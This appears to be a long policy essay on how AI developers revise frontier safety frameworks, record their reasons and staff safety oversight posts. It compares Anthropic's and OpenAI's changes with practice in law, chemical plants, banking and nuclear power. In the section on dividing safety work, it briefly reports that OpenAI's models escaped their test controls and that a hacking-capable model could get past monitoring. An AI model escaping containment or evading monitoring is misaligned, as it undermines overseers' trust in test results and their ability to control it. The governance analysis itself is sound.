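Anthropic's description of the old policy is closer to the critics' reading than to Karnofsky's. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the previous policy had committed it to making its own models acceptably safe, whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund also read the old policy as a commitment to pause. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people that impression and wishes it hadn't.

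In a footnote, he writes that people give different accounts of what changed because they understood the goals differently when Anthropic adopted the first policy. The public statements fit this. Karnofsky blames design flaws, while Hubinger points to the lack of regulation. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how promising policy and coordination would be by now.

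### Two readings of one security standard

The dispute over ASL-3 security is a smaller example of the same problem. Karnofsky's colleagues, who had to apply the standard, disagreed about whether it covered theft by skilled employees with authorized access.

Each side could cite the policy's wording. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised that attackers not backed by a state would be unlikely to succeed and that states couldn't steal a model without significant expense. Its definition of non-state attackers mentioned hackers, terrorists and industrial spies, but not employees. By version 2.1, Anthropic had added "internal employees" to the groups the standard had to stop. A footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, which supports the stricter reading. But in the same footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk", so someone who favored the easier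 reading could argue that a brilliant engineer with full access was among the risks those controls didn't have to cover.

This disagreement could have arisen without anyone leaving. It could have stayed hidden for a long time, because both groups could support the same sentence until Anthropic had to decide which controls to build. Anthropic hasn't published any record of what the original drafters intended, so outsiders can't tell whether the May 2025 amendment, which excluded all sophisticated insiders, clarified that intent or overruled it.

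### Lost, disputed or rejected?

The reason for a rule can be lost, disputed or rejected. All three can end with the same deletion, but they leave different evidence.

| The reason is | What has happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | Nobody with power over the clause knows why it exists | The people revising it give no reason for it, or one that contradicts documents from when the company adopted it, and they never consult its author |
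| Disputed | People who were there had different reasons | Drafts or messages from the time give incompatible purposes, or teams apply the clause differently before anyone proposes changing it |
| Rejected | People know the reason and decide that something else matters more | The case for the change describes the old reason accurately and argues against it |

The pause commitment was both disputed and rejected. Karnofsky set out the main arguments for it, including the hope that a company's pause would alarm governments into acting. He then argued that in the current political climate, pausing would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its rivals. He may be wrong, but he hasn't forgotten what the commitment was for. The ASL-3 security standard was disputed, because teams disagreed about it while carrying it out.

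This conclusion relies heavily on what people said in 2026, when most of them had a position to defend. Messages from the summer of 2023 would be better evidence, especially any in which Anthropic's leaders discussed what they would do if a rival refused to stop. They might show that leaders already knew they wouldn't pause alone and hid this from everyone else while employees told outsiders the opposite, which would be worse than a misunderstanding. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited enormously from its employees' belief in the commitment, wherever the belief came from. That benefit gives the company a motive to deceive them, but it doesn't show that anyone did.

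OpenAI's persuasion category is a more likely case of forgetting, because Aleksander Madry, whose team had maintained the framework, had moved to other work by the time the company dropped the category. OpenAI's published reasons for dropping it could have come from people who had rejected the original concern about elections or from people who had never heard of it.

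## Can written reasons preserve a policy's intent?

Written reasons can preserve a policy's intent if people write them when they make the decision and include the arguments they rejected. AI developers mostly publish arguments for the policy they chose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all listed changes in their latest revisions and given some reasons, but none has said who objected or how its overseers voted.

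A rationale record is a written account of why a company adopted or changed a provision, which alternatives it rejected and who decided. Outsiders have to assemble one from changelogs, redlines (marked-up comparisons of two versions), announcements and, for Anthropic's largest policy rewrite, a personal essay by Holden Karnofsky.

### What developers publish now

Anthropic's safety policy includes a changelog covering every version. Some entries explain the old rule as well as the new one. When it downgraded its self-copying threshold in 2024, Anthropic wrote that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. A successor can therefore tell that the old threshold was a stopgap rather than a response to a forgotten test result.

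The longest explanations don't always go with the biggest changes. Anthropic explained the small July 2026 revision in five numbered paragraphs, but its changelog entry for version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment, is two sentences long and refers readers to the company's announcement for the reasons. Its policy page offers redlines for several minor revisions but none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text, so a table matching each old commitment to its replacement would have been more useful.

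Anthropic's accounts of a revision can also differ. On its website, it wrote that neither of the two main updates in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance. In the changelog it said much the same, but added that redefining the AI research threshold had involved "some substantive changes". Someone who read only the website would have had less reason to check the redline.

Anthropic's rules require it to record what changed between versions of its policy, but not why. Its stricter rules for Risk Reports require staff to ask colleagues for criticism of a draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to pass that criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic did the same for policy changes, directors would see the objections before they voted.

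Anthropic's archive of old safety goals is a better model. It keeps each retired goal's original wording, the date it was set and its target date. For the goal of finding jailbreaks better than outsiders could, Anthropic recorded "moderate confidence" of success and warned that research progress was hard to predict. Anyone judging whether that goal was ambitious can use the company's February 2026 assessment instead of relying on people's memories.

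OpenAI gave general reasons for its 2025 rewrite and published five criteria for choosing which risks to track. It said a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria also suggest what evidence might lead OpenAI to return persuasion to the framework, although it didn't promise to do so.

The table scores each revision on six items, with one point for "yes" and half a point for "partly". It includes two Anthropic revisions because the latest one was small.

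| Item | Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | Google 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Partly: summary but no redline | Yes: numbered list and redline | Partly: log omits some lost commitments | Partly: list may be incomplete |
| Why | Yes | Partly: reasons for three of five changes | Partly: few reasons for individual clauses | Partly: brief reasons |
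| Alternatives rejected | Yes: in Karnofsky's essay | Partly: one rejected reading of a threshold | No | No |
| Dissent | Partly: objections without names | No | No | No |
| Who decided | Partly: lead drafter and offices | Partly: offices only | Partly: offices only | No |
| What would justify reversal | Partly: Karnofsky's general conditions | No | Partly: criteria for tracking a risk | No |
| Total out of six | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |

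Without Karnofsky's essay, version 3.0 would score about two points, half its current score and the same as OpenAI's rewrite. He wrote that the views in the essay were his own and not Anthropic's, so the fullest explanation of the company's largest policy change isn't an official record. Most of that explanation might not exist if he had been less willing to argue with critics in public.

OpenAI has another chance to record its reasons in the rewrite it announced in August. Constantin reported that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin also described most of the text as dating from December 2023, although OpenAI had rewritten it in April 2025. A history beside each clause would clear up such confusion.

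### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. One honest paragraph of justification would probably satisfy the law, because the developer doesn't have to publish a comparison with the old text, the alternatives it rejected, any dissent or the names of the people who approved the change.

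This duty also doesn't always cover the policies that outsiders follow most closely, because OpenAI and Anthropic both handle SB 53's requirements in separate documents. Anthropic could apparently drop a commitment from the RSP without having to give California an explanation, as long as doing so didn't also require a material change to its compliance document.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each time signatories update their framework, they must include a changelog that describes how and why they changed it, with a version number and date. They must also give the updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. At least once a year, they must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it.

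The regulator can therefore learn more than the public, which may get only a summary. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. But the Code doesn't require even the changelog the regulator receives to include rejected alternatives or dissent.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish a justification for material changes, so it leaves out the same information. New York is also creating an office to oversee large developers, and that office might ask for more.

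None of these laws requires a company to explain why it replaced the person who applies its framework.

Even a weak duty to explain can affect decisions, perhaps before anyone reads the explanation. Karnofsky helped write a public report on how Anthropic met its ASL-3 standard. He recalls that when colleagues later considered changing the ASL-3 safeguards, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update. He thought this discouraged risky changes without forbidding them, though his account is one insider's impression.

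### How other fields record their reasons

Legislatures leave drafts, committee reports, hearings and recorded votes, which courts sometimes use to interpret an unclear law. This legislative history preserves rejected alternatives well, because a defeated amendment stays on the record with the names of its supporters. It is less useful for establishing a single intent, since members can vote for the same words for different reasons. People can also manipulate it. In *Exxon Mobil v. Allapattah* (2005), the US Supreme Court warned that staff and lobbyists might use committee reports to get results they couldn't get into the law.

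Engineers have a method called design rationale. In one version, which the design theorist Horst Rittel helped develop around 1970, people write down each question, the possible answers and the arguments for and against them. For OpenAI's persuasion category, the question would be how to handle the risk, and the answers might include keeping the category, studying the risk without setting thresholds or relying on usage rules. The method preserves the losing arguments well, but it takes a lot of work, and the people who benefit years later are usually not the ones who did it.

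In 2011, the software engineer Michael Nygard proposed keeping short records of important decisions. A team writes a page or two about each one, covering the circumstances, the decision, its status and its consequences. If the team later changes its mind, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Nygard worried that newcomers who don't know the reason for a decision can only accept or change it blindly. His format had no separate section for rejected options, though later templates added one.

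These three methods record decisions about a text or a design. They may name the people who made each decision, so a successor knows whom to ask, but they don't require anyone to review the effect of replacing those people.

Chemical plants come closer. US rule 29 CFR 1910.119(l) applies to plants with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Before changing a chemical, technology, equipment or procedure, a plant must consider:

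- the technical basis for the change;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any changes needed to operating procedures;
- how long the change will last;
- who has to authorize it.

Workers affected by the change must be trained before the process restarts. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a valve for another that meets the same specification.

This management-of-change review has an advantage over SB 53 because the plant must complete it before the change, when any problems it finds can still stop the change. SB 53 lets an AI developer publish its justification up to 30 days afterward. The plant must also decide how long the change will last, which would be useful for any company that relaxes a safeguard to meet a deadline.

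The federal rule doesn't list personnel changes among the changes that need a review. After the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, to extend the rule to reorganizations, staffing changes and budget cuts. OSHA didn't change the rule, but in 2009 it issued guidance saying that an organizational change needs a review if it affects something the rule covers, such as operating procedures. California went further in 2017 by requiring its oil refineries to assess certain organizational changes, including staff cuts, before making them.

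Under a rule like California's, OpenAI might have had to assess the effect of dividing up its preparedness work before doing so. A new Head of Preparedness wouldn't count as a replacement in kind either, even with the same title and powers, because the new head would lack some of the previous head's knowledge.

A review only helps if the company waits for the result. The federal rule already applied to BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. Most of the victims died in or near a trailer for which BP had started a management-of-change review. Contractors moved into the trailer before BP had finished the follow-up work.

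### A record for the pause commitment

The change to Anthropic's pause commitment is a good test of how much of a policy's intent outsiders can reconstruct, because few framework changes have received so much public explanation. The earlier wording is the promise that opens version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

| Field | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Anthropic replaced a general promise with promises to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead, or when all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them | Nothing important |
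| Date | Karnofsky began pressing for the change in February 2025; it took effect on February 24, 2026 | Dates of the drafts and of the board's approval |
| Original purpose | Disputed: to keep Anthropic's own models acceptably safe, or mainly to make staff work urgently on safeguards | Messages from the original drafters in 2023 |
| Reason for change | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful set the pace | How much commercial pressure mattered |
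| Alternatives rejected | Publish the new reports but keep the promise; save the new policy until Anthropic needed its escape clause | Whether the board considered either one |
| Objections | Staff may work less hard without the threat of a pause; rivals may weaken their policies too | Who objected, and whether they changed their minds |
| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Trust | The vote and the Trust's advice |
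| Grounds for reversal | Much stronger political support for slowing the industry | Anthropic's own conditions, and a date for reviewing them |

Karnofsky gave reasons for rejecting both alternatives. He argued that keeping the old promise alongside the new safety goals would have left staff with two incompatible plans, one based on what they could achieve and the other on what would make the risk very low. He thought that waiting until Anthropic needed the escape clause might have taught other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. A successor could test both arguments against what happened later. For instance, if rivals dropped their commitments soon after version 3.0, changing the policy early didn't prevent the bad example he feared.

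The gap in the last row would be the most useful to fill. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document that he may adapt for publication. Without that document, a future officer could know why Anthropic dropped the commitment but not when to restore it.

OpenAI says it already documents why it accepts a model's remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. It could do the same for each policy clause it weakens. For a clause on persuasion, one condition might be a test showing that a model could change many people's votes.

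### Lawsuits, deference and hindsight

Company lawyers have a good reason to dislike candid records. If an engineer wrote a memo saying that dropping a test was dangerous and somebody later got hurt, the victim's lawyers would want to show it to a jury.

But the engineer's warning would probably exist anyway, in an email or a chat message. A rationale record would add the company's answer to it, which could help show that the company had taken reasonable care. A company with no good answer would be worse off in court, but that gives the public little reason to oppose keeping such records.

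Publicity can also make people less frank. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee names dissenters soon after each meeting and publishes full transcripts about five years later. After members learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings would become public, the less experienced ones seemed to prepare more thoroughly, but they also became more conformist, according to a study by the economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat. An AI developer could reduce this problem by publishing the objections immediately and the objectors' names years later, if at all.

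Another objection is that the people who drafted a rule may not deserve deference. They may have been wrong, and in 2023 they knew much less about these models than their successors do. This is a strong argument against treating their written reasons as binding, but knowing those reasons can still make a bad rule easier to remove. Anthropic could replace its self-copying threshold more confidently because it knew the threshold had been a stopgap.

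American administrative law has a sensible standard for explaining policy changes. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but doesn't have to prove that it is better than the old one. The agency may have to explain more if people have relied on the old policy. Some people chose jobs partly because of Anthropic's pause commitment. AI developers aren't federal agencies, but under the same standard Anthropic would have needed to give a fuller official explanation than two sentences and a link.

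The hardest objection to answer is that people can decide first and invent reasons afterward. The Trump administration, for example, said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal emails and drafts showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and in 2019 the Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived. The written justification alone would not have revealed this.

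AI developers should therefore keep dated drafts and objections along with the final explanation. To prove the dates without revealing anything sensitive, a company could publish a cryptographic hash of each file on the day of the decision, then show the file to a court or an outside reviewer later. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and editing the file changes the code. People could still write a false reason that day, but they couldn't revise it without detection after learning how the decision turned out.

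## What happens when safety oversight depends on one person?

Even a full record of a policy's reasons is of little use unless somebody has the job of acting on it. At OpenAI, that job appears to have been empty for about 14 of the 37 months since October 2023. At Anthropic, one cofounder has probably held the equivalent job for more than two years, and the company has published no limit on how long he can stay. Depending on one person can hurt a company when that person leaves, but also when they stay for years and nobody checks their judgment.

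### The posts as written

The table compares three posts, using Anthropic's July 2026 policy and OpenAI's April 2025 framework. OpenAI's decision-making rules don't mention a Head of Preparedness, so the column for that post relies mainly on the job listing that SiliconANGLE described.

| | Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | Chair of the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI |
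|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Approves releases and proposes policy changes with the chief executive; interprets the policy; reviews major contracts; oversees resources; receives reports of breaches | Leads work on threats, tests and risk thresholds; determines when a model needs more safeguards | Makes any final decisions the group needs; handles urgent cases with leadership |
| Reporting line | Not stated | Within the Safety Systems department | Not stated; the group advises leadership |
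| Other jobs | Jared Kaplan is also chief science officer | None known for Dylan Scandinaro | Sandhini Agarwal also ran OpenAI's other safety governance work |
| Term | None | None published | Expected to rotate; one year, according to a spokesperson |
| Removal | No rule | No published rule | No rule, but leadership appoints the chair |
| Vacancy or deputy | Anthropic must keep the post, but has no deadline for filling it and names no deputy | Nothing published | No provision |

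Anthropic's officer has much more formal power than OpenAI's Head of Preparedness. The officer reviews contracts, for example, and can object before a sales team promises a customer something the policy doesn't allow. The Head of Preparedness can conclude that a model needs another safeguard, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and controls the resources.

Anthropic gives the release decision to the chief executive and the officer together but does not explain what happens if they disagree. If each needs the other's consent, the officer has a veto. But nothing in the policy stops the chief executive from then replacing the officer, so the veto depends on the officer's position in the company. When Anthropic filed to go public, Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive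 a missed revenue target. One way to protect that authority would be a rule on removing the officer.

### Tenures and gaps

| Post | Holder | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Sam McCandlish | September 2023 to October 2024 | Up to 13 months |
| | Jared Kaplan | Since October 2024, probably | Almost 26 months so far |
| Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | 9 months |
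| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Lilian Weng until November 2024 | July 2024 to late March 2025 | 8 months |
| | Nobody | Late March 2025 to February 3, 2026 | 10 months |
| | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026, reportedly | 5 to 6 months |
| | Nobody named | Since the end of July 2026 | 4 months so far |
| Chair of the Safety Advisory Group | Sandhini Agarwal | From about February 2025 | End date unknown |

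No Head of Preparedness has lasted ten months, so the longest period in that part of the table is the vacancy. The last gap is less certain because OpenAI denies disbanding the preparedness team, but the company hasn't named a new head.

Several people shared the duties during the ten-month gap. OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards were necessary. Other teams handled capabilities, evaluations and the safeguards themselves. Johannes Heidecke, who ran Safety Systems from 2024, was responsible for the preparedness evaluations, according to Stan. The spokesperson thought Candela would probably stay involved in some way, but SiliconANGLE reported that by December he was leading OpenAI's recruiting.

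Heidecke and Agarwal were therefore probably the best people for Scandinaro to ask about the previous year. Less than six months later, Heidecke announced that he was leaving, and Scandinaro reportedly changed jobs within the same month. OpenAI made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems while it looked for a permanent replacement. If only one of Heidecke and Scandinaro had left, the other could have briefed the successor.

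### What goes missing when the person leaves

A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was compartmentalized, and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised". In a company like that, one well-informed manager may be the only person who can tell staff which commitments they are supposed to carry out.

An unwritten norm is only safe to rely on while the managers who accepted it are still in charge. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had followed OpenAI's working norms at the time, and that Mikita Balesni had checked with his managers throughout. They worried that conduct everyone considered normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next. OpenAI had changed its head of safety less than three months before it fired them, though nobody has shown that this contributed to the firings.

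Anthropic has a similar weakness in how it interprets its policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls" on what the policy means, but the policy doesn't require the officer to write them down. The dispute over whether ASL-3 security covered skilled employees shows how much can depend on one interpretation. A new officer would inherit the policy without a record of earlier decisions, and might reverse one by accident.

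A departing safety leader can hand over information more easily than authority. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". This is one person's opinion, but it describes a common problem. Colleagues may accept a delay from a manager because they respect that manager's judgment or know that the chief executive does. A successor with the same title has to earn that respect, possibly during a dispute about a release.

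When a safety leadership post is vacant, work without a deadline is the most likely to stall. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, and OpenAI released it in September 2026 under the old framework. The Head of Preparedness post had been vacant for more than ten of the roughly 16 months in between.

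The vacancy may not have caused the delay. Scandinaro had at least five months in the post without publishing a revision, and OpenAI wrote a new framework for regulators during that time. It also prepared its biology safeguards while the post was empty. Somebody has to make decisions when a model is about to come out, but the company can put off a revision until the new head arrives.

A vacancy would also affect the two companies differently. OpenAI's leadership can decide on a release without the Safety Advisory Group or a Head of Preparedness, so an empty post doesn't have to delay a product. Under a literal reading of Anthropic's policy, nobody can approve a Risk Report without an officer in post. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to fill the post quickly, but it could also tempt the company to choose whoever is available and agreeable.

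### When the officer stays too long

Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic has promised to have a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its policy. The post has apparently never been vacant. For Anthropic, a bigger risk than a vacancy is that an officer with so many powers is hard to challenge.

Kaplan's other job as chief science officer adds to the problem, because a chief science officer presumably wants the company's research to succeed and the Responsible Scaling Officer may have to delay its results. Kaplan is also one of the cofounders who together control the general shareholder vote, so other shareholders couldn't force him out. His long experience is valuable, but an officer who approved a testing method in 2024 will find it hard to see its flaws in 2026, and junior colleagues may not want to point them out. There is no public evidence that he has used his position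 badly.

Anthropic has some checks on the officer. Staff can report a breach to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer, and reports about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. That review excludes "substantive outcomes", so it would catch a missing signature but wouldn't catch a bad decision. Outside reviews of Risk Reports do cover the reasoning, and in one of them METR disagreed with Anthropic about its AI research threshold. These reviews protect against an entrenched officer better than a rule about complaints, which only works if somebody is willing to complain.

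OpenAI tries to prevent entrenchment by rotating who serves on its Safety Advisory Group. Its spokesperson said that one-year terms balanced "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". The written rule sets a one-year term for members but is looser for the chair, who is only "expected to rotate". OpenAI appears not to have announced whether Agarwal is still chair, although a strict one-year term would have ended in early 2026.

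One year is a very short term for this work. A new chair might need several releases to learn which teams exaggerate their results and which tests are unreliable, and would then have to hand over the role. US law lets the lead partner on a public company's audit serve for five years before they must rotate off, even though audits follow much more settled rules.

Leadership can also reappoint members, which would preserve some experience. But a member who has just advised against a release would then need the people who wanted that release to renew the appointment. Leadership could drop a critic every year without dismissing anyone or giving a reason. A single three-year term, with members leaving in different years, would bring in new people without requiring anyone to seek reappointment. The outgoing chair could stay on as an ordinary member for a few months.

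### One owner, one team or many

Putting one senior executive in charge of all safety oversight makes it clear who approved a dangerous model if one is released. The executive can also go straight to the chief executive or the board without first persuading a committee. But nobody is an expert in all of biology, hacking and AI research, and an executive with another full-time job can't read all the evidence. The arrangement also fails completely when that person leaves, unless a deputy is ready to take over.

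A separate team is less fragile than one person because several people know why a test exists and can correct each other. The original Preparedness team had this advantage, and The Next Web pointed out that regulators, reporters and staff could all identify who was responsible for calling a model too dangerous. But engineers may ignore a separate team's warnings. The team is also easy to abolish, since a company can move all its members to other work and truthfully report that no safety staff lost their jobs.

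OpenAI now favors dividing the work among specialists who are closer to the people building the models. A good argument for this is that a hacking expert who works alongside engineers may notice a model's new ability weeks before a formal test, when it is still easy to change the training or add a safeguard. A central team that gets the finished model can often only ask for a delay. The Next Web noted that many security organizations have made the same change and considered it an improvement.

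Critics worry that nobody will consider all the risks together. The best argument for their view is in OpenAI's own framework, which warns that a model that is good at hacking and can work on its own for long periods could get past the company's monitoring and compromise its ability to track "all other risks". Suppose the biology specialist sees low scores on a weapons test and clears the model. The hacking specialist knows that the model can break out of its test environment, which makes every score less trustworthy, but has no responsibility for biology. Both have done their jobs properly, but the company has cleared a model on evidence it shouldn't trust. This example is plausible because OpenAI's models escaped their test controls in July.

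OpenAI can reply that its specialists on hacking, biology and self-improving AI all report to Jain. She can combine their findings if she has the time, staff and authority to act on them. But if Jain reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, Glaese has to weigh any safety objection against the research schedule she also manages. The Safety Advisory Group also sees evidence on every subject, but it mostly relies on other people's reports.

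The Next Web proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. OpenAI has passed this test so far, because it disclosed the September incident that made it halt training until October. The test is limited because outsiders can't count the times when OpenAI should have paused and didn't.

A combination of the three designs would probably work best. Specialists could stay with the engineers, while a small central team with its own staff reads all their results and looks for risks that span subjects. One officer would have final responsibility for objecting, and a deputy could also object. This would cost more than any one of the designs, and some work would be duplicated. But it would keep the early information that OpenAI wants from integration without asking specialists to judge risks that fall partly outside their subject. The bank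 studies also suggest that the whole arrangement matters more than the standing of one officer.

### Handover rules in banking and nuclear power

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires banks to state what each senior manager is responsible for and to keep a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. A regulator must approve each senior manager.

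The regime also requires a bank to take all reasonable steps to give new senior managers the information they could reasonably expect to need, including unresolved breaches and regulators' concerns, and to keep records of how it did so. Under official guidance, handovers should include judgment and opinion as well as facts and figures, because a new manager needs to know which problems are urgent. If a manager leaves unexpectedly, the rules have traditionally let a stand-in serve for up to 12 weeks without approval, whereas OpenAI's longest gap lasted about 45 weeks. In 2025, regulators proposed making the 12-week rule more flexible.

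A rule like this would have been especially useful to Scandinaro, who took over a job nobody had held since the previous March. A note Candela wrote before leaving would still have been available in February. The rule works less well after a bitter dismissal, when the departing manager may refuse to help, and lawyers might remove the frank opinions that make a note useful.

Britain's nuclear regulator controls reorganizations at the sites it licenses. The last of the 36 standard conditions it attaches to each site license covers organizational capability. Regulators introduced this condition after a 1998 audit of Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, found that years of reorganization had weakened the site's management and technical expertise.

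Under condition 36, an operator must keep enough money and staff to run the site safely. Before changing its structure or staffing, it must grade the change by its importance to safety and document why the change would be safe. The regulator can order it to stop the change. Operators usually also keep a "nuclear baseline", a list of the posts and skills the site needs. Making this list shows where only one person can do an essential job, which a company might otherwise not notice until that person leaves.

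An AI developer could adopt much of this without waiting for a law:

- It could list its essential safety posts and name a trained deputy for each, with the power to sign or refuse a release.
- A departing officer could write a handover file covering open disputes, past interpretations of the policy and promises that are close to being missed.
- The company could announce a vacancy and the stand-in's name within a week, and set a deadline for a permanent appointment.
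- Removing the officer could require the consent of the board's safety committee or, at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- Before splitting or merging a safety team, the company could document who would take over each duty and who would still judge the overall risk.

The handover file would be the easiest to introduce and would help even if the company did nothing else. Requiring consent to remove the officer would protect the officer's independence most, but it would also make a poor officer harder to replace, so it would work better with a fixed term. A developer can't give itself an outside regulator with the power to stop a reorganization. The closest substitute is a board committee that hears about the plan before the staff do.

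There is little evidence that such rules prevent disasters. When the Bank of England's regulatory arm evaluated the Senior Managers Regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved people's behavior, but those firms were answering their own regulator.
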